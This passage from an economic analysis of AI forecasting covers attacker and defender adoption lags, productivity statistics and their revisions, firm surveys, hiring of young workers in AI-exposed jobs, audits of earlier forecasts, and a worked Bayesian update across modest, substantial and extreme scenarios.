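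Hong and colleagues found no sign that mid-2025 models had reached this threshold. But the top of their interval, a 2.6-fold increase, would also be about 10 percentage points, so the trial does not quite rule out an effect of that size. The trial also used simplified tasks and supplied the materials, so succeeding in it is easier than building a virus unaided.

A cautious estimate of harm uses high values for the attackers' inputs and a low value for defences. Doubling each of the first four inputs multiplies the result by 16, so a forecaster should publish the central estimate next to the cautious one.

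### When defenders adopt AI later than attackers

If firms adopt AI for security more slowly than criminals adopt it for attacks, the share of attacks that firms stop will fall, as in the last column of the example.

The Government Office for Science reports that an openly available model typically matches a private one about three months after the private model's release, and calls this delay "almost nothing" for adoption across society. About one in four UK firms used AI in 2026, and at those firms fewer than a third of employees did. If a hospital takes a year to approve a security tool built on a new private model, attackers could have an equally capable open model for nine months before the hospital starts using the tool.

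Giving defenders early access, as Project Glasswing did, can reverse this order. One participant, the security company Palo Alto Networks, said the latest models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. But customers remain exposed to a flaw until they install the update that fixes it. Attackers can study the update to learn what the flaw was, so publishing a fix can briefly increase the danger to customers who are slow to install it.

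Slow adoption also has some security benefits. A firm that does not let AI agents read its email or move its money has fewer agents for an attacker to hijack. In one of the office's faster scenarios, rapid integration of AI into payment systems makes cyberattacks more damaging. A forecaster should therefore estimate separately how fast attackers adopt AI, how fast defenders adopt it, and how far organisations connect it to important systems. A cautious estimate of harm could combine slow adoption by defenders with fast adoption by attackers, even if the GDP estimate is based on slow adoption throughout the economy.

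## Checking an estimate against incoming data

An estimate for 2030 also implies results for earlier years, so a forecaster can start checking it early, though for AI these early checks are not very conclusive. Korinek and colleagues note that AI's measured effects on the labour market have been muted, which could mean either that AI is a modest technology whose effects will stay small or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change. GDP in their three scenarios differs by only a few tenths of a percent until mid-2026.

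The scenarios separate late. Subtracting each one's growth during 2029 from its result for 2030 gives GDP gains at the start of 2029 of 1.2 percent (modest), 4.7 percent (substantial) and 15.8 percent (extreme). Because half of the extreme gain arrives during 2029, a forecaster who watches only output will find out very late which scenario is happening, whereas the inputs give earlier signs.

### Output per hour

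US output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew while hours stayed flat. Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the whole year, so the other three quarters averaged only about 1.6 percent.

Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year. That is well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle (2007 to 2019) but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. Over almost seven years, the extra 0.8 points a year has raised output per hour by about 5.5 percent. AI can explain only part of this increase, because nearly three of those years passed before ChatGPT's release. The modest inputs of Korinek and colleagues imply that AI had raised output per hour by about 0.6 percent by mid-2026, about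 a tenth of the extra growth. If workers are right that AI saves them 2.2 percent of their hours, and they use all of that time productively, AI could explain up to two fifths of it.

Revisions to productivity growth are as large as the effect a forecaster is looking for. In the modest scenario, AI's whole contribution in 2027 is about 0.2 percentage points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.6 percent, then raised it to 4.9 percent five weeks later. It also raised growth over the year from 2.1 to 2.4 percent. Earlier in 2026, the Bureau lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing output. That revision and a good fourth quarter raised average annual growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

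Those revisions started an argument, which Imas summarises, about whether AI had begun to affect the national productivity figures. Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in February 2026 that it had, citing productivity growth of about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. Jason Furman, until then a sceptic, accepted in March that AI may be contributing, noting that productivity was 2.2 percent above the level the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020. Imas also changed his mind.

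Their case has since weakened slightly. Furman put growth over the year to the end of 2025 at 2.8 percent, but by the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 2.4 percent, although more people were using AI. A forecast made in January 2020 also did not account for the pandemic or its effects, so beating that forecast is weak evidence about AI in particular.

Better evidence comes from the industries that use AI most. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in France and the United States while the industry's value added has risen. A productivity gain from AI would produce this pattern. But computer programming is too small a part of the economy to change the national figure much.

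### What firms say they have gained

In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80 percent of firms said that AI had not affected their productivity or employment over the past three years. France's central bank surveyed some 7,000 firms in early 2026, and 31 percent of those using generative AI said they had already seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026).

An average gain can still be positive when most firms have none. If a fifth of firms gained 3 percent and the rest nothing, the average would be 0.6 percent. Imas describes a survey of nearly 750 chief financial officers by Salomé Baslandze and colleagues. The officers' answers imply that AI raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services and 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The officers thought they had gained considerably more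 than their revenue showed, much as the developers in METR's study overestimated how much AI sped them up.

Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues studied 12,000 European firms and estimated that adopting AI raises a firm's labour productivity by 4 percent, with no loss of jobs in the short run. Their study, also in Imas's review, does not rely on anyone's impression of AI. If firms employing a third of all workers adopted AI, national labour productivity would rise by about 1.3 percent. The data run from 2019 to 2024, so the estimate partly reflects older kinds of AI.

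Firms expect larger gains from AI than they have reported so far, but their expectations are still cautious. The executives in Yotzov's survey expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. Over roughly the same period, AI adds about 0.7 percent to GDP in the modest scenario and about 4 percent in the substantial one, so the executives' expectations are much closer to the modest scenario. Their employees expect employment to rise by 0.5 percent. Genre and Parpais also find that French firms expect larger gains and a moderately negative effect on jobs within three years. However, the Banque de France (2026) reports that across the euro area, manufacturers and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because fast-growing firms may be keener to use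 AI.

### Jobs for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most discussed evidence on jobs. It uses US records from the payroll company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, using ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

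The study finds no sign of job losses across the economy. Total employment at these firms rose by 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed occupations. Older workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

AI explains this pattern better than high interest rates or remote work, both of which the study checks directly. Education is harder to rule out. Employment growth for young workers differs by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, but controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9. A weak market for graduates could therefore explain much of the gap. The data cannot distinguish this from the possibility that AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that universities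 teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's real effect.

The timing and the sample pose two other problems. Exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging around the pandemic. Morgan Frank and colleagues, whom Imas cites, find that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), which summarizes the ADP research, traces this discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. It presents the results as descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused.

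*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tests whether the Danish firms that adopted AI are the ones that stopped hiring. It links a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations, to official records of pay and hours. It finds the same decline in jobs for young people in exposed occupations, but the decline is no larger at workplaces that encourage the use of chatbots. For workers who use chatbots, it rules out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2 percent.

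The Danish result is strong evidence against a simple story in which a firm buys a chatbot and dismisses its juniors. It has three limits as a check on a forecast for 2030:

- The records end in December 2024, before most firms had agents that could carry out long assignments.
- Comparing adopters with other firms misses any effect the two share. If a firm without AI stops hiring because it expects to need fewer people soon, it makes the adopters' hiring look normal.
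- The study does not measure output after 2022, so it cannot show whether productivity rose. Workers can produce more in the same hours for the same pay.

Evidence from US firms that adopted AI points the other way. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used résumés to track 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. According to Imas, junior employment fell sharply at firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI, compared with firms that had not. These firms probably went further with AI than a Danish workplace that encourages chatbots, which may explain the difference. They may also have been reorganising for other reasons.

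French data resemble the American data on hiring and the Danish data on total employment. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, find that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI. They also find no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer people are also leaving their jobs, which helps explain how hiring can fall without a visible drop in the number of employees.

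The French finance ministry's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations by an unknown amount, and has not yet reduced overall employment. A drop in hiring of young people matters for policy, but it hardly helps to choose between the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, because their model does not distinguish workers by age.

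### Auditing the inputs of earlier forecasts

No published forecast of AI's effect on output has been proven wrong yet, because most have years to run and the effects they predict are too small to detect, but their inputs are easier to check.

| Forecast | Input | Assumed | Observed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Work done with AI after ten years | 4.6 percent | 6.3 percent of hours, by workers' reports; 1.4 percent of work, by the Korinek inputs |
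| Acemoglu, 2024 | Labour saved per task | 27 percent | 26 percent, by workers' reports |
| Arnon, 2025 | Time for 40 to 50 percent of workers to use a comparable technology | Ten years | Under four years |
| Filippucci and colleagues, G7 | US firms using AI regularly in core functions by 2034 | 30 to 60 percent | 25 percent using it in any function |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | US work hours assisted by AI in 2030 | 10 percent | 6.3 percent |

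The cautious forecasts underestimated how quickly people would start using AI but were nearly right about how much time it would save them. The data do not yet contradict the OECD's assumption about firms, because a firm that uses AI in one function may be far from using it regularly in core work.

An estimate's total can be right even if one of its inputs is wrong. Taken at face value, workers' reports imply that AI has already raised TFP by about 1.1 percent, more than Acemoglu allows for a whole decade. This figure is correct only if every hour saved becomes an hour of useful output. In Denmark, 85 percent of chatbot users say they spend the time they save on other tasks, and nobody has measured what those tasks are worth. If workers overstate their use of AI, or fill the saved time with less valuable work, Acemoglu's total could still be right.

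Official productivity data cannot show whether the estimate is right. A gain of 1.1 percent since late 2022 is about 0.3 percentage points a year, and a single revision can move the figures by that much. It makes sense to replace the inputs that proved wrong and recalculate, without claiming that the old total was also wrong.

### Indicators that separate the scenarios

The table takes the share of work done with AI at the start of 2028 from the logistic curves of Korinek and colleagues. It scales the figures for employment and labour's share in proportion to the growth in AI use, so those are rough. For productivity, it applies the working formula and then each scenario's ratio of GDP gain to TFP gain. The model has no measure of task length, so the task-length row pairs the scenarios with three of the earlier assumptions about progress: slowing from a 7-month doubling time, slowing from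 a 3.6-month doubling time, and continued doubling every 3.6 months.

| Indicator at the start of 2028 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI, percent (1.4 in mid-2026) | 2.2 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Work hours assisted by AI, percent, if workers' reports grow in proportion (6.3 in spring 2026) | 10 | 17 | 34 |
| Length of software task AI completes half the time (1 working week in November 2026) | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 12 weeks |
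| Employment in office and professional work, percent change since mid-2026, relative to the labour force | −0.2 | −1 | −5 |
| Labour's share of income, change since mid-2026 in percentage points | −0.1 | −0.8 | −3 |
| Addition to growth in output per hour during 2027, percentage points | 0.2 | 1.3 | 4 |

The share of hours assisted by AI is the most useful of these because it comes out every quarter and its projected values differ between scenarios by a factor of more than three. If it keeps growing at its pace since late 2024, it will reach about 10 percent at the start of 2028, which is the value in the modest scenario. A reading of 14 percent or more by late 2027 would be good evidence that the modest scenario is too low.

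Task length is a leading indicator of capability but a poor guide to use, because the length of the tasks firms hand over depends on trust and on how easily someone can check the results. A forecaster should track companies' internal figures, such as those from OpenAI and Google, alongside METR's, because a widening gap between them means capability is growing faster than use.

Employment in office and professional jobs can reveal the extreme scenario by early 2028, but it can't distinguish between the other two scenarios, because an ordinary slowdown could easily reduce employment in these jobs by 1 percent.

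Labour's share of income in nonfarm business was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau's series began in 1947. That level is not comparable with the model's 60 percent, which covers the whole economy. Over the past year, output per hour rose by 2.4 percent and real hourly pay by only 0.7 percent. If firms' prices rose as fast as consumer prices, labour's share fell by almost one percentage point, more than it falls by 2030 in the modest scenario. But the share was falling for decades before generative AI, and profits can rise for many reasons. A fall of this size is evidence of AI's impact only if it is concentrated in industries that use AI heavily.

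### How far one good quarter should move a forecast

A forecaster who has assigned probabilities to the scenarios can use Bayes' rule to update them when a new figure comes in. The forecaster multiplies each probability by how likely the new figure would be if that scenario were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

We can check the scenarios against the 4.9 percent growth in output per hour by assuming that productivity would grow by 1.8 percent a year without AI, a rate between that of the last business cycle and the long-run average. At their mid-2026 pace, the scenarios add about 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 percentage points to that rate. The starting probabilities are those that economists gave to slow, moderate and rapid progress in the survey by Karger and colleagues, though these categories match the scenarios only loosely.

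The size of ordinary fluctuations matters most. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* (2026) warns that quarterly productivity figures often swing widely. Growth in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.4 percent in the first estimate, as Newsroom America reported, and the next quarter's was 4.9. The example assumes a standard deviation of 2.5 points around the expected rate. With a normal distribution, the relative likelihood of a result x is then

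e^(−(x − expected growth)² ÷ (2 × 2.5²))

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the figure, percent | 39 | 47 | 14 |
| Expected growth in output per hour, percent a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Relative likelihood of 4.9 percent in one quarter | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Probability after the quarter's 4.9 percent | 34 | 48 | 18 |
| Probability after the year's 2.4 percent instead | 38 | 49 | 13 |

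The best quarter in six years raises the probability of the extreme scenario from 14 to 18 percent. The Bureau's first figure of 3.6 percent would have raised it to 16 percent. The year's growth is better evidence, because averaging four quarters halves the standard deviation if their fluctuations are independent. Using the year's growth leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. A forecaster should use either the quarter or the year, since the year already includes the quarter.

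A forecaster who underestimates the noise will overreact. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same quarter would raise the probability of the extreme scenario to 26 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was also 4.9 percent, with growth of only 1.9 percent over the year, but no lasting acceleration followed.

The same method shows that productivity growth will help distinguish the scenarios once there is a figure for all of 2027. The modest, substantial and extreme scenarios imply growth of about 2.0, 3.1 and 5.8 percent that year. If actual growth were 3.1 percent, the probability of the modest scenario would fall from 39 to 35 percent, the substantial scenario would rise from 47 to 63 percent, and the extreme scenario would fall from 14 to 2 percent. Low growth would count somewhat less against the larger scenarios than this calculation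 suggests, because firms reorganising around AI can record lower productivity at first.
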